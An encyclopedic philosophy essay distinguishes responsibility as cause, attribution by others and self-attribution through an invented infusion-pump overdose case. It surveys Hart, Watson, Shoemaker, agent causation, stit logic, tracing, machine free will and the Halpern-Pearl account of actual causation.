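# Three senses of responsibility for an agent's actions: cause, attribution by others and self-attribution

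## Three questions about one action

Responsibility, in philosophy and law, is a relation between an agent and something the agent did or brought about. An agent here is whatever chooses between options and acts on the choice. Aristotle asked when people deserve blame some two thousand years before the word "responsibility" existed. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility*, the word came into use in modern European languages only towards the end of the eighteenth century, in debates about governments that answer to their people, and twentieth-century philosophers then tied it to free will.

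Someone who asks "Who is responsible for this?" may want to know which agent's choice caused the result, whom a community will hold to account for it afterwards, or which agent considers itself responsible. The answer to all three questions is often the same, so people rarely have reason to separate them.

In an invented case, a nurse on a night ward sets an infusion pump, which delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a fixed rate. The doctor ordered 5 millilitres an hour, but she enters 50 and skips the second check that the ward's rules require. Within the hour the patient stops breathing. A colleague revives him, but he has lasting brain damage. A year later, the members of an inquiry read the pump's log and the staff rota, question the nurse and her manager, and decide who owes the family an explanation, who pays, and whether the nurse keeps her licence. She has blamed herself since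 that night and may well continue to, whatever they decide.

Responsibility as cause is an agent's responsibility, at the moment of choice, for what that choice brings about. Its bearer is the nurse at the keypad, with more than one rate open to her. It depends on what followed from her choice and what would have followed from another, so it would hold even if nobody ever opened the log. (It does not require agent causation, the metaphysical thesis that an agent, and not only events within it, can cause something.)

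In attribution by others, a community holds a person responsible over time. A person here means a bearer of responsibility whom others can identify again later and hold to account. The inquiry needs such a person because its members must be able to summon the woman who stood at the pump a year ago, and any sanction must apply only to her.

Self-attribution means that an agent holds itself answerable for an action or its result. The nurse does this when she thinks "I did that to him" and means that she is answerable for it, not just that she caused it.

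| | Responsibility as cause | Attribution by others | Self-attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who attributes | Anyone who can trace the effects of the choice; it holds even if nobody does | A community: an inquiry, a court, colleagues, the family | The agent itself |
| To whom | The agent as it was when it chose | A person whom others can identify again | The agent, as "I" |
| At what time | The moment of choice, whenever someone discovers it | Afterwards, sometimes for years | From the act onwards |
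| On what evidence | The options open, the option taken, what each would have led to | Logs, testimony, duties, signs of intent | Memory, knowledge of one's own intention, what others report |
| With what consequence | None by itself; it explains the result | Blame, sanctions, a duty to explain or repair | Guilt or regret, apology, attempts to repair |

Each kind of responsibility can occur without the others. If the inquiry misreads the rota and disciplines a nurse who was at home that night, others hold her responsible even though her choices did not cause the injury. If the nurse keyed in 5 and the pump's motor ran fast, but she still believes her finger slipped, she holds herself responsible for an injury her choice did not cause. She may go on believing this even if the inquiry clears her. Finally, her choice can cause the injury even if nobody, including the nurse, ever connects the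 injury with the pump.

Now suppose the pump is set by an AI agent, a software system, usually built on a language model, that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal. The agent reads the doctor's order, selects a rate from those the pump accepts, and sends 50. Responsibility as cause changes least, because the system selected 50 when 5 was available, and the patient stopped breathing as a result. Attribution by others is harder. By the time the inquiry meets, the vendor may have replaced the model, and the hospital may have run several copies of it that night. The inquiry can call the vendor's engineers, the managers who bought the system and the doctor who let it run unwatched. If none of them seems fit to answer for the harm, philosophers call the case a responsibility gap. Self-attribution is hard to establish from words alone. A language model can produce the sentence "I set the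 rate too high, and I am sorry", but it could produce the same sentence about a pump that another program had set, so the sentence doesn't show that anything has taken the act as its own.

### Causing and being at fault

The nurse caused the injury. Whether she was at fault is a separate question, though the two are easy to confuse. Tognazzini (2013), in *Responsibility*, imagines knocking over an expensive vase at a friend's party. However it happened, he is part of the causal explanation for the broken vase. But when the host asks who is responsible, she probably wants to know whom to blame, and perhaps who will pay. If the guest bumped the vase out of malice, the host has grounds to blame him and to make him pay.

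In other cases, a person causes an outcome but does not seem to deserve any blame for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion, with no reason to expect one. Johnson, in *Responsibility*, gives the example of a driver who runs a stop sign because she is having a heart attack. The first person seems blameless because they did not know what the switch would do, and the driver because she could not control the car.

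Control and knowledge are the two usual conditions of moral responsibility. Tognazzini traces them to Book III of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* and calls them widely accepted but vague. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, finds a similar pair at the centre of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's work: a cognitive capacity to understand the considerations relevant to one's action, and a volitional capacity to direct one's behaviour.

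The vagueness matters because philosophers disagree about what control is. Some hold that an agent controls an action only if it could have done otherwise. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold instead that control depends on whether the agent can recognise reasons and act on them. A hypnotised man fails their test because he would do the same thing whatever the reasons against it.

The knowledge condition can be met without actual knowledge. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, the agent must have been aware of the likely consequences, or could and should have been aware of them. The nurse's critics need the second clause, because she did not know that she had keyed in 50. She would have known had she done the second check, which the ward's rules required.

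The same encyclopedia entry reports a principle that could extend the nurse's responsibility to the patient's brain injury. This is the philosopher Carolina Sartorio's Principle of Derivative Responsibility, on which responsibility can pass from a cause to its effect. Someone who is responsible for one event is also responsible for a later event that it brings about, provided she meets the knowledge condition for the later one. The principle applies only if the nurse is already responsible for something earlier in the causal chain. If the extra zero was an unwitting slip, the best candidate is her failure to make the check. But an omission may be a mere absence, and it is not obvious that absences cause anything. One reply is that a causal link in the strict sense is unnecessary, and that it may be enough that the injury would not have occurred if she had made the check.

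A person can escape blame through what the philosopher Gary Watson calls an excuse or an exemption. Suppose the pharmacy had mislabelled the drug, and 50 was the right rate for what the label described. The nurse then has an excuse because she was not careless, and her colleagues still expect her to take care. Suppose instead that a visitor's small child pressed the keys. The child has an exemption because nobody could reasonably have demanded better of it.

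An AI agent that misread a smudged order would have something like an excuse, but only if it is the kind of thing that can be responsible, and it may not be. Fischer and Ravizza require some receptivity to moral reasons, and a system could adjust every rate correctly for weight, age and drug without having any. On their view, such a system would be exempt from responsibility even if it met a less demanding standard of control and knowledge, though it would still have caused the injury.

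### Hart's four senses

The best-known division of responsibility is Hart's. In *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), he used the word "responsible" in different senses to tell the story of a sea captain who got drunk every night of a voyage and lost his ship with everyone else aboard. As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of his passengers (role responsibility). He was responsible for the loss of the ship (causal responsibility). Doctors thought him responsible for his actions, meaning he was sane enough to understand and control them (capacity responsibility). Courts found him responsible for the deaths and the lost property, and he is also morally responsible for them (liability responsibility).

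All four senses apply to the nurse. The infusion was her duty before she touched the pump, her keystroke caused the overdose, she was of sound mind, and the inquiry may find her liable. Johnson combines the senses in saying that a person is typically blameworthy when she had the capacity, did something she was not supposed to do, and thereby caused a harm. The senses don't always apply together. For example, a manufacturer that did everything possible to make its product safe may still have to pay for a defect.

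Hart sorts the senses of "responsibility" by what is ascribed (a duty, a causal contribution, a mental capacity or a liability), not by who ascribes it. In his story of a captain who lost his ship, the captain always maintained that the exceptional winter storms were responsible for the loss. Karin Boxer, in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*, labels each use of the word in the story with its sense, and she gives the captain's plea the same label as the narrator's statement that the captain lost the ship. This is right about meaning, since both are claims about causes. But the narrator is describing someone else, while the captain is refusing to accept responsibility for the deaths himself, so a division by standpoint would separate their claims.

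Hart's causal sense is also wider than responsibility as cause. In his scheme, a storm or a worn pump motor can be causally responsible, though neither chooses anything. A human being can also figure in a causal story without acting in it. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, considers a man who is struck by someone else, falls against a third person and knocks him down. Unless some action by the falling man, such as shouting a warning, would have kept the third person on his feet, he figures in the story much as a toppling wardrobe would. On this view, it does not matter whether he was able to perform that action. The nurse would be in the same position as the falling man if a porter had shoved her hand onto the keypad.

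Hart does mention time, in a remark about grammar that Boxer picks up. We say that a living person *was* responsible for an outcome when we mean that she caused it, and that she *is* responsible when we mean that she is liable for it. The nurse caused the outcome that night, and a year later she is still liable for it. Once the person has died, "was responsible" could mean either. Hart treated the tense as a sign of which sense is meant, but did not base his classification on it.

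Hart's list is one of several, and the number of senses a list includes depends a good deal on its purpose. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg, working at the same time, listed ten or eleven, which Gardner thinks he could have cut to four or five. Vincent (2010), in *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts*, distinguishes six. Cane (2016), in *Role Responsibility*, divides Hart's liability responsibility into attribution, accountability and liability.

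### Attributability, answerability and accountability

A second established division lies wholly within moral responsibility. Watson began it in 1996 with the case of a vicious criminal who was himself the victim of an abusive childhood. The man's cruelty is his own, in that it expresses what he stands for, and Watson calls this attributability. Yet many people hesitate to blame him, since they suspect that such a childhood would have ruined them as well. The hesitation concerns accountability: whether others may fairly make demands of him and respond with anger or sanctions when he fails to meet them. (Attributability is a relation between an act and the agent's values. It is not the same as attribution by others, which is something that people do.)

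Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, added answerability to the other two. An agent is answerable when others can assess the reasons it saw as justifying its action. Talbert (2016), in *Responsibility from the Margins*, a review of Shoemaker's later book of that name, explains that the book matches attributability to the quality of an agent's character, answerability to the quality of its judgement, and accountability to the quality of its regard for others. The argument for separating the three types rests on people who seem to qualify for some but not others. On Shoemaker's view, a psychopath may deserve disdain for his cruelty, although he lacks the empathy that would make him a fit target for the anger that goes with accountability. Some adults with mild intellectual disabilities are poor candidates for criticism of their moral judgement but are able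 to feel what they have done to someone.

Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, replied to Shoemaker that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. Much of the dispute concerns an imaginary couple, George and Martha. In one story, George gives Martha her least favourite flowers every anniversary, and she is quietly disappointed. In the other, he has several affairs, and she swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker finds mere answerability in the first story and accountability in the second. Smith imagines that Martha finally loses her temper about the flowers. George has done exactly what he did before, so it would be odd if he had acquired a new kind of responsibility. She argues that the difference between the flowers and the affairs is how serious the failure is. This seems a good reply to the two stories, though it does less to explain the case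 of the psychopath.

Whoever is right, all three types can be judged from a single standpoint. The members of the inquiry could ask whether the skipped check shows a careless character, whether the nurse had a defensible reason for skipping it, and whether she cared enough about the patient. The nurse could ask herself the same questions. Shoemaker is not sorting by standpoint, since he places guilt, which the nurse feels, in the same family as resentment, which the patient's relatives feel. P. F. Strawson called both reactive attitudes.

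Watson comes closer to dividing responsibility by standpoint. He describes attributability as concerning the individual's relation to her own behaviour, and accountability as part of a social setting. *Holding others responsible* starts from his remark that responsibility has three places: someone is responsible to others for something. When the nurse blames herself, she fills two of these places, as the person responsible and as the person she is responsible to.

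The contrast between judging oneself and judging others also appears in older philosophy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents Kant as concerned mainly with the basis on which a person treats herself as responsible, and followers of Hume as concerned with how people judge and influence one another. Both traditions deal with judgements about an act, whereas the causal question is what the nurse's choice brought about before she or anyone else judged it.

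## The agent as cause at the moment of choice

The overdose the nurse gave had many causes. The pump accepted ten times the rate the doctor had ordered, nobody else was watching, and the drug slows breathing. Her keystroke was also a cause, but it was something she did. It would not have been her action if a porter had shoved her hand onto the keypad. Philosophers disagree about what makes the difference. Some think the nurse herself is a cause of the ordinary keystroke, in addition to any events within her. Others think it is enough for the right mental events to cause the movement.

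### Agent causation

Thomas Reid, a Scottish philosopher, is the usual starting point for the view that the nurse herself is a cause. In *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788) he described an agent as having "power over the determinations of his own will", and he thought that only a being with a will could cause an event. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm revived the view in the twentieth century to escape a dilemma. If earlier events made the nurse press the key, the act seems not to have been up to her, but if nothing made her press it, the act seems to have been an accident, and so not up to her either. Chisholm answered that she caused it herself. On his view, the chain of events behind the injury runs back through the pump and her finger to an event in her brain, and it stops there because the nurse, rather than another event, caused that event.

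C. D. Broad, a Cambridge philosopher, objected that a person is the wrong sort of thing to explain an event. If the nurse pressed the key at 2.14, a full account of the cause should help to explain why she pressed it then, and not at 2.10 or never. But the same nurse was on the ward at 2.10, so if she is the whole cause, the cause was present then without its effect. A defender could reply that something in her changed at 2.14, perhaps that she formed an intention. But that change is an event, and it now seems to be the cause instead of the nurse.

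Timothy O'Connor, who defends agent causation, replies that an explanation of the act includes the reasons for which the agent acted, and people have reasons at particular times. At 2.10 the nurse had not yet read the order. Reading it gave her a reason to set the pump but did not make her set it, and she was not in a position to cause that act until she had read it. This reply seems right, but it explains only why she did not act at 2.10. It does not explain why she acted at 2.14 when she could have acted for the same reasons at 2.15.

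Clarke (1990), in *An Agent-Causal View of Free Will*, gives events a larger role. He allows that earlier events may cause a free act probabilistically. Reading the order might make it very likely, though not certain, that the nurse will set the pump within a minute. Because such events happen at particular times, his view can explain the timing of an act as well as anyone can explain the timing of a chance event. The agent herself causes the ordering of reasons on which she acts. If the nurse has a reason to hurry and a reason to make the second check, she causes the reason to hurry to count for more.

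A drawback of this view is that her contribution is hard to detect. If two nurses had the same reasons and the same chances of skipping the check, their records would look alike even if only one had the power that Clarke describes. Clarke posits the power because he thinks that praise and blame require it. He argues that an agent in a deterministic world would be a product of the distant past and would deserve neither, however well she reasoned. This argument is about desert, so it gives no reason to think that agent causation is necessary for responsibility as cause.

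### Actions as effects of mental events

In *The Metaphysical Presuppositions of Moral Responsibility*, Steward (2012) describes the rival view, the Causal Theory of Action, as the orthodox one, although she rejects it. On this theory, an agent acts when mental states and events cause a bodily movement in the right way. Beliefs and desires give rise to an intention, which produces the movement, perhaps together with the belief that now is the time. The nurse acted because her intention to start the infusion moved her finger, whereas no intention of hers moved it when the porter shoved her. The theory does not include the agent as a further cause, and it applies equally well if every event in the chain was inevitable.

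The theory needs the words "in the right way" because of cases like this one from Donald Davidson. A climber is holding another man on a rope and realises that he could save himself by letting go. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His belief and desire have caused the movement they gave him a reason to make, but his letting go is not an action. Steward knows of no account of the right way that deals with all such examples without being circular. She suspects that often one can only add that the agent has to be the source of the movement, which is what the theory was meant to explain.

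She also thinks the theory leaves out too much. People pace, fidget and do things out of habit, often without any belief or desire that would explain the movement. In her view, even the term "bodily movement" presupposes an agent, because only agents have bodies. Fidgeting matters little to responsibility for choices, though, and the theory's defenders could speak of the movements of a system's own parts instead of bodily movements. The climber case is harder for them to answer, because it concerns an outcome that someone wanted and brought about.

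Both sides agree, however, that the nurse acted in the ordinary case and did not act when the porter shoved her. An account of responsibility as cause can start from that agreement, but it must also explain how an agent's choice is related to what follows. Logicians have given an explanation that does not depend on which side is right about the metaphysics.

### Seeing to it that

Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff introduced this logic, called stit (short for "seeing to it that"), in the late 1980s. In *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility*, Ramírez Abarca (2023) uses a rich version of it to define several kinds of responsibility. His models arrange moments in a tree, where each moment has one past but may have several possible futures. A history is a complete path through the tree, representing one course the world might take, and many histories can pass through the same moment.

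An agent's choice at a moment is a partition of the histories that pass through that moment, dividing them into groups so that each history belongs to exactly one. Each group is an action open to the agent. By acting, the agent settles that the world will follow some history in the chosen group, but not which one. Histories that share a later moment must belong to the same group, because an agent cannot choose between histories that have not yet separated. When several agents choose at the same moment, every combination of their choices must be possible, so that no agent's choice can remove another's option.

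The deliberative stit operator, which John Horty and Belnap studied in the 1990s, has two conditions. An agent α sees to it that φ, at a moment *m* on a history *h*, if and only if:

1. φ is true on every history in the group that α chooses on *h*;
2. φ is false on at least one history that passes through *m*.

In symbols this is [α]φ ∧ ¬□φ, where [α]φ stands for the first condition and □φ means that φ is true on every history through the moment. Under the first condition, the agent's choice must guarantee φ. The second excludes anything that would have happened anyway, so no agent counts as seeing to it that the sun rises.

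Suppose the nurse programs the pump before the drug reaches the ward. At the same moment, a pharmacist in another building chooses between a full-strength bag and one at a tenth of that strength. The patient stops breathing only if the nurse sets the rate to 50 and the pharmacist chooses the full-strength bag. There are four possible histories. Each person's choice rules out two of them, and the two choices together determine which one happens.

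| | Full-strength bag | Weak bag |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of 5 | *h*1: patient breathes | *h*2: patient breathes |
| Rate of 50 | *h*3: patient stops breathing | *h*4: patient breathes |

On *h*1 the nurse sees to it that the patient keeps breathing, because he breathes on both histories in her row and there is a history, *h*3, on which he does not. The pharmacist fails the first condition on *h*1 because the column for the full-strength bag includes *h*3. On *h*4 the pharmacist, not the nurse, sees to it that the patient keeps breathing, and the nurse guarantees only that the pump runs at 50.

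On the harmful history, *h*3, the nurse does not see to it that the patient stops breathing, since he breathes on the other history in her row. For the same reason, neither does the pharmacist. Their two choices together leave only *h*3, so they see to it as a pair. Ramírez Abarca covers such cases by distinguishing passive from active responsibility. An agent is passively responsible when it allows an outcome that it was to some extent able to prevent. Each of them allowed the injury, since the nurse could have guaranteed the patient's breathing by choosing 5, and the pharmacist could have done so by sending the weak bag.

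The conditions do not require the agent to know what she is doing. Ramírez Abarca takes from Jan Broersen, another logician, a distinction between three kinds of responsibility. Causal responsibility requires only agency. Informational responsibility also requires that the agent acted knowingly, and motivational responsibility further requires that she intended to bring about the result. A nurse who believes she has keyed in 5 can see to it that the pump runs at 50. She is causally responsible for the rate, but not informationally or motivationally.

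Stit works poorly when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose, ignoring the pharmacist, that a rate of 50 would stop the breathing of nine patients in ten, and a rate of 5 that of one patient in a thousand. The row for 50 now includes a history on which the patient breathes, so the nurse does not see to the injury even when it happens. The row for 5 includes a history on which he stops breathing, so she could not have guaranteed his safety either. Setting the rate to 50 instead of 5 made the injury 900 times more likely, but she did not see to it or, if prevention requires a guarantee, allow it. Most choices with distant effects are like this one. The logic describes what people do directly, such as setting a rate, much better than it describes the consequences. To describe those, it would have to drop the demand for a guarantee and measure how much difference the choice made, as analyses based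 on structural causal models do.

### Tracing an act to an earlier choice

A stit formula concerns a choice at a single moment, so it fits synchronic responsibility, an agent's responsibility for an act at the time of acting. But in some of the clearest cases of responsibility, the agent doesn't have the relevant choice at that moment. A drunk driver who runs over a cyclist may by then be too drunk to see her or brake in time. If responsibility required control at that moment, he would have the same excuse as the driver who had a heart attack at the stop sign.

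Tracing is the usual explanation of why he has no such excuse. Theorists trace the driver's responsibility to an earlier moment, when he was sober, had his car keys in his pocket and ordered another drink. He had control over what he did then, and he knew, or should have known, that he might drive home and hurt someone. Fischer and Ravizza need tracing because their theory requires an agent to be able to respond to reasons, and a very drunk man may be unable to.

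On the deliberative operator, he did not see to the cyclist's injury when he ordered the drink, because he might still have fallen asleep in the bar, taken a taxi, or met nobody on the road. Tracing usually leads to a moment at which the agent only raised a risk, so any theory that relies on it must accept earlier choices that did not guarantee the outcome.

Manuel Vargas raised a different problem in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005). His best-known example is Jeff, a middle manager who dismisses employees with casual cruelty. Cruelty comes so naturally to Jeff that he is unaware of doing anything wrong. He became like this on purpose at about fifteen, because he had noticed that unpleasant boys were popular with girls. Most people would hold him responsible for how he treats his employees. But his conduct traces back to a choice he made as a schoolboy, when he could not reasonably have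 foreseen that it would lead to a brutal round of dismissals decades later. Either Jeff is not responsible, or people can be responsible for acts without meeting the knowledge condition at any point.

Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied that Vargas describes the outcome too specifically. Jeff could not have foreseen these particular dismissals, but he could have foreseen that he would treat some people badly if he made himself unpleasant. Similarly, the drunk driver is responsible even though he did not foresee hitting this particular cyclist. The reply is persuasive for Jeff, who set out to acquire the trait, but less so for someone who acquires a bad habit without choosing it. If the nurse skipped the second check because she trained on a ward where nobody made it, tracing leads back to when she was a student copying her teachers, and it isn't obvious that she should have known then what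 would follow.

### The regress argument

Once a theorist has traced an act to an earlier choice, someone can ask what made the agent choose as she did then. Galen Strawson turned this question into an argument that nobody is ever ultimately responsible for anything. Farnsworth (2017), in *Can a Robot Have Free Will?*, puts its starting point as the demand that a free agent be the cause of itself. In slightly more detail, the argument runs as follows:

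1. When someone acts for a reason, she acts as she does because of the way she is, in her character, preferences and beliefs.
2. To be ultimately responsible for the act, she must therefore be ultimately responsible for the way she is.
3. To be responsible for that, she must have chosen to be that way, and chosen on the basis of preferences she already had.
4. She must then be responsible for those earlier preferences as well, which takes a still earlier choice, and so on without end.

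Nobody has made an infinite series of choices, so nobody is ultimately responsible. Suppose the nurse skipped the check because she cares more about speed than about rules. If she once decided to become a faster nurse, she did so because she already valued being quick, and eventually the explanation reaches things she never chose, such as her upbringing. The argument does not assume determinism. If a random event in her brain had made her skip the check, she would not have chosen that event either.

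Compatibilists, who think that determinism leaves room for free will and responsibility, tend to dispute the second step. List (2025) points out in *Can AI systems have free will?* that judges deciding whether a defendant acted freely distinguish planned crimes from harm done while sleepwalking, and competent adults from people acting under compulsion. They don't ask whether the defendant controlled the whole process that formed his character. If the law required such control, nobody could be legally responsible for breaking a contract, and the idea of free will would no longer be useful.

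This shows that courts can do without ultimate responsibility. It does not refute Strawson, who can agree that sleepwalkers differ from planners and still deny that anyone deserves to suffer for what they did. He meant a kind of responsibility that could make it just to reward people with heaven or punish them with hell, and the reply gives no reason to believe in that. His argument still leaves enough for responsibility as cause. Wherever the nurse's preference for speed came from, she could have keyed in 5, and the patient would then have kept breathing.

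### Machines as causes

An AI agent that sends 50 to a pump when it could have sent 5 fits the table of histories as well as the nurse does. But a thermostat would fit a similar table if switching the heating on counted as choosing it, and a thermostat is responsible for a warm room only in the sense that a storm is responsible for a shipwreck. Applying the table to machines therefore requires settling which of them choose. The philosopher van Lier finds the question of whether language models are agents at all more interesting than the claim that they act without intelligence. The answer may not be a simple yes or no, since *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) distinguishes several kinds and levels of agency.

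List proposes three conditions that he regards as jointly necessary and sufficient for free will. The system must be an intentional agent, pursuing goals on the basis of beliefs and desires. It must sometimes have alternative courses of action. It must also have causal control, meaning that its intentional states make the difference to what it does. For example, if the pump agent had not aimed at a rate of 50, it would not have sent 50, and if it had the same aim in similar circumstances, it would send 50 again.

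List uses "belief" to mean only a state that represents how things are, and "desire" to mean a state that represents how they are to be. Critics point out that a language model may answer the same question differently when the wording changes, which counts against its having stable beliefs. List follows the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann in treating whether models have beliefs as a largely empirical question. Training a model to predict text might produce belief-like states as a by-product, since an accurate picture of the world helps with prediction.

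Having alternatives seems to be the harder condition for a computer to meet, because it executes its instructions one by one. If its complete physical state allows only one next step, a single history passes through each moment, and the two stit conditions can never both hold. List answers that possibility depends on the level of description. Describing the pump agent by its goals and information leaves out the exact state of its circuits. Many circuit states fit that description, and some may lead to 5 and others to 50. At the level of agency, both futures are possible, although each circuit state leads to only one. List makes the same argument about human beings and their neurons, so anyone who rejects it for machines needs another explanation of how people have alternatives if their brains are deterministic.

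List tests whether a system meets the three conditions by asking whether there are good explanatory reasons to view it as meeting them. A chess computer seems to weigh its moves, but it fails the test because an equally good and simpler explanation treats it as a rule that takes each position to the next. The thermostat fails for the same reason. The first version of the paper, from late 2024, set a stricter test than the final one, requiring that viewing a system as a choosing agent be indispensable to explaining it. Both tests raise the worry that whether a machine chooses may depend on how well people understand it. If engineers learned to explain the pump agent's every output from its circuits, it would be odd if the agent stopped choosing as a result. List can reply that a good explanation is only evidence of agency and does not create it, but then he needs to explain what that agency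 is.

Farnsworth sets much stricter conditions: a self, more than one option with some chance of happening, and a non-random internal way of choosing between them. The agent must generate its options from a model of itself that predicts what each would lead to, and rank them by a goal it produces internally. For what he calls deep free will, it needs at least two levels of choice and goal, so that it chooses what to want as well as what to do. He thinks computers could meet most of these conditions fairly easily.

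They fail the requirement of having a self. For Farnsworth, a self is a system that builds itself and whose parts depend on the whole to exist, as in a bacterium. He calls this a Kantian whole. People design the Mars rover, assemble its body and program its goals, so on his view it remains a tool, however sophisticated. The rover and its design team together seem to meet the requirement. The pump agent would fail for the same reason as the rover, and the candidate for a free agent would be some larger system that includes the vendor's engineers.

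Sven Nyholm, a philosopher of technology, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He describes machine agency as a collaboration that humans initiate, supervise and manage. List replies that a system that acts only when prompted can still make choices while it is active, much as a hibernating animal is an agent for part of the year.

Farnsworth's requirement of self-construction is meant to answer Strawson, but does so only in part. A bacterium did not choose its highest goal, which natural selection gave it. Farnsworth accepts this and concludes that no agent, including humans, is ultimately free, and that freedom comes in degrees, which could be measured by counting the levels of goals. But if an agent can have some freedom with a goal supplied by evolution, it is not clear why a goal supplied by engineers should rule that out. Where a system's goals came from matters to whether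 it made itself, but much less to whether its selection of 50 at a given moment caused the pump to run at 50.

Frank Martela, a Finnish philosopher and psychology researcher, applied List's conditions to newer systems in 2025. Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?* outlines his argument. A generative agent combines a language model with memory, planning and the means to carry out its plans. It sets itself goals, breaks them into steps and adjusts its tactics to what it perceives. Martela's examples are Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, and Spitenik, an imaginary assassin drone. He argues that the only workable explanation of their behaviour is that they have goals, face alternatives and act on their intentions. He concludes that they have "functional" free will. He does not claim that they are conscious, or that their intentions alter physical chains of causes.

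The imaginary drone adds little to the case, because Martela can stipulate whatever behaviour needs explaining. Voyager is better evidence, but the claim that no other explanation would work is strong. Someone might explain much of what such an agent does by its instructions and stored text, without calling any of that an intention. The weaker claim, that explanations in terms of goals are the most useful available, is more plausible, and List's final version requires only that.

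Martela suggests that moral responsibility may move from the developer to the AI agent. He and List both recognise that meeting the three conditions would not be enough for this, and List adds that a morally responsible agent must be capable of moral thought. Responsibility as cause, however, can belong to the developer and the agent at once. In *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, Aalto University's press release on his study, Martela observes that developers who instruct an AI to behave in a certain way also pass on their own moral convictions. The pump agent's developers chose its instructions months before it selected a rate, and a patient's injury may depend on both choices.

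## Measuring what one choice contributed

An injury can depend on a developer's instructions, the infusion rate an AI agent selected and the bag a pharmacist sent. Investigators usually want to know which of these choices caused the injury and how much each contributed. Stit logic helps little here because it attributes to an agent only what the agent's choice guaranteed. Another line of work starts from the idea of an actual cause, a factor that caused the outcome in a particular case. For example, "the rate of 50 stopped this patient's breathing" names an actual cause, while "this drug slows breathing" states a general tendency.

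### When "but for" fails

Under a simple legal test for actual causes, a choice caused a harm if the harm would not have happened but for that choice. In the earlier case of the nurse and the pharmacist, a different choice by either of them would have kept the patient breathing, so the test correctly counts each choice as a cause, even though neither person saw to the injury.

The but-for test fails when causes are redundant. Suppose the drug is more potent, the nurse keys in 50 instead of 5, and the pharmacist sends a bag at ten times the right strength. Either mistake alone would have stopped the patient's breathing, so correcting only one would not have prevented the injury. By the but-for test, then, neither the nurse nor the pharmacist caused it.

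*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses a well-known example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later, so her throw fails the but-for test even though it broke the bottle.

The test also counts too many things as causes. As Hiller and Heitzig (2021) point out in *Quantifying Responsibility with Probabilistic Causation*, it makes a person's birth a cause of anything she does in her fifties. They describe a common repair, the NESS test, which defines a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. If five people push a car off a cliff and three could have moved it, no single person's push was needed. But each push was needed within some group of three, so each is a cause. The NESS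 test also counts both mistakes as causes in the case of the potent drug, since either is sufficient by itself. It is less clear how NESS excludes Billy, whose accurate throw also looks sufficient to break a bottle.

### Structural causal models

Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed a more elaborate test in 2001 and have revised it since. It applies to a structural causal model, which describes a situation with variables and equations. Some variables, called exogenous, stand for background factors that the model does not explain, such as whatever made the nurse hurry. Each of the other variables has an equation that determines its value.

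For the potent drug, let *R* be 1 if the nurse sets the rate to 50 and 0 if she sets it to 5. Let *B* be 1 if the bag is too strong and 0 if it is right, and let *H* be 1 if the patient stops breathing. Either mistake is enough to stop the patient's breathing, so *H* = max(*R*, *B*). To work out what would have happened if the nurse had set the rate to 5, one replaces the equation for *R* with *R* = 0 and solves the remaining equations again. This does not change *B*, and the result does not depend on why she might have chosen differently.

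In Halpern's 2015 version, a setting of one or more variables, *X* = *x*, is an actual cause of an outcome φ if it meets three conditions:

1. *X* = *x* and φ both actually happened.
2. There is a (possibly empty) set of other variables *W* such that, if *W* keeps its actual values *w* and *X* takes some other value *x*′, φ does not happen. In symbols, [*X* ← *x*′, *W* ← *w*]¬φ.
3. *X* contains nothing superfluous: no smaller part of it meets the other conditions.

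If *W* is empty, the second condition is the but-for test. Holding some facts fixed lets the definition count Suzy's throw as a cause. The model needs a variable for each throw, one for whether each rock hits the intact bottle, and one for whether the bottle shatters. Suzy's rock hits if she throws it. Billy's hits if he throws it and hers has not already hit. The bottle shatters if either rock hits.

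In the actual case, Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and Suzy does not throw, no rock hits and the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. If Billy does not throw, Suzy's rock still hits, and no actual fact we could hold fixed would change this, so his throw is not a cause. The third condition excludes irrelevant parts from a cause. Without it, Suzy's throwing and sneezing would count as a cause of the bottle breaking.

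The result is different for the potent drug, where only changing both the nurse's rate and the bag saves the patient. The cause is therefore the pair of mistakes, and each mistake is part of a cause. Earlier versions of the definition allowed *W* to take values it did not actually have, which lets us suppose that the pharmacist sent the right bag. The rate then makes the difference, so on those versions each mistake is a cause in its own right. Halpern remarks that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes on his newer definition, which suggests that the disagreement here is mostly about words.

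In another of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant in a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, both companies are but-for causes. If it takes 50, the two together are the cause. If it takes 80, the 2015 definition makes A the only cause, because A's pollutant would have killed the fish whatever B did. The earlier versions give the same answer if A could only have dumped 100 kilograms or none, but make B a cause as well if A could have dumped an intermediate amount, such as 50. Halpern is not sure which answer is right. He observes that the law typically treats B as a contributing cause, and asks whether B's status should depend on what A might have done.

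The verdict also depends on which variables the modeller includes. Suppose lightning and an arsonist's match both ignite a dry forest, and either alone would have burned it down. Halpern's definition counts the two together as the cause. If the model also has variables that record whether the fire started from the match alone, the lightning alone or both, then the match and the lightning are each a cause by themselves. He regards this as a merit, since someone who includes those variables presumably cares how the fire started. But two investigators with the same facts can then disagree about causes because they built different models.

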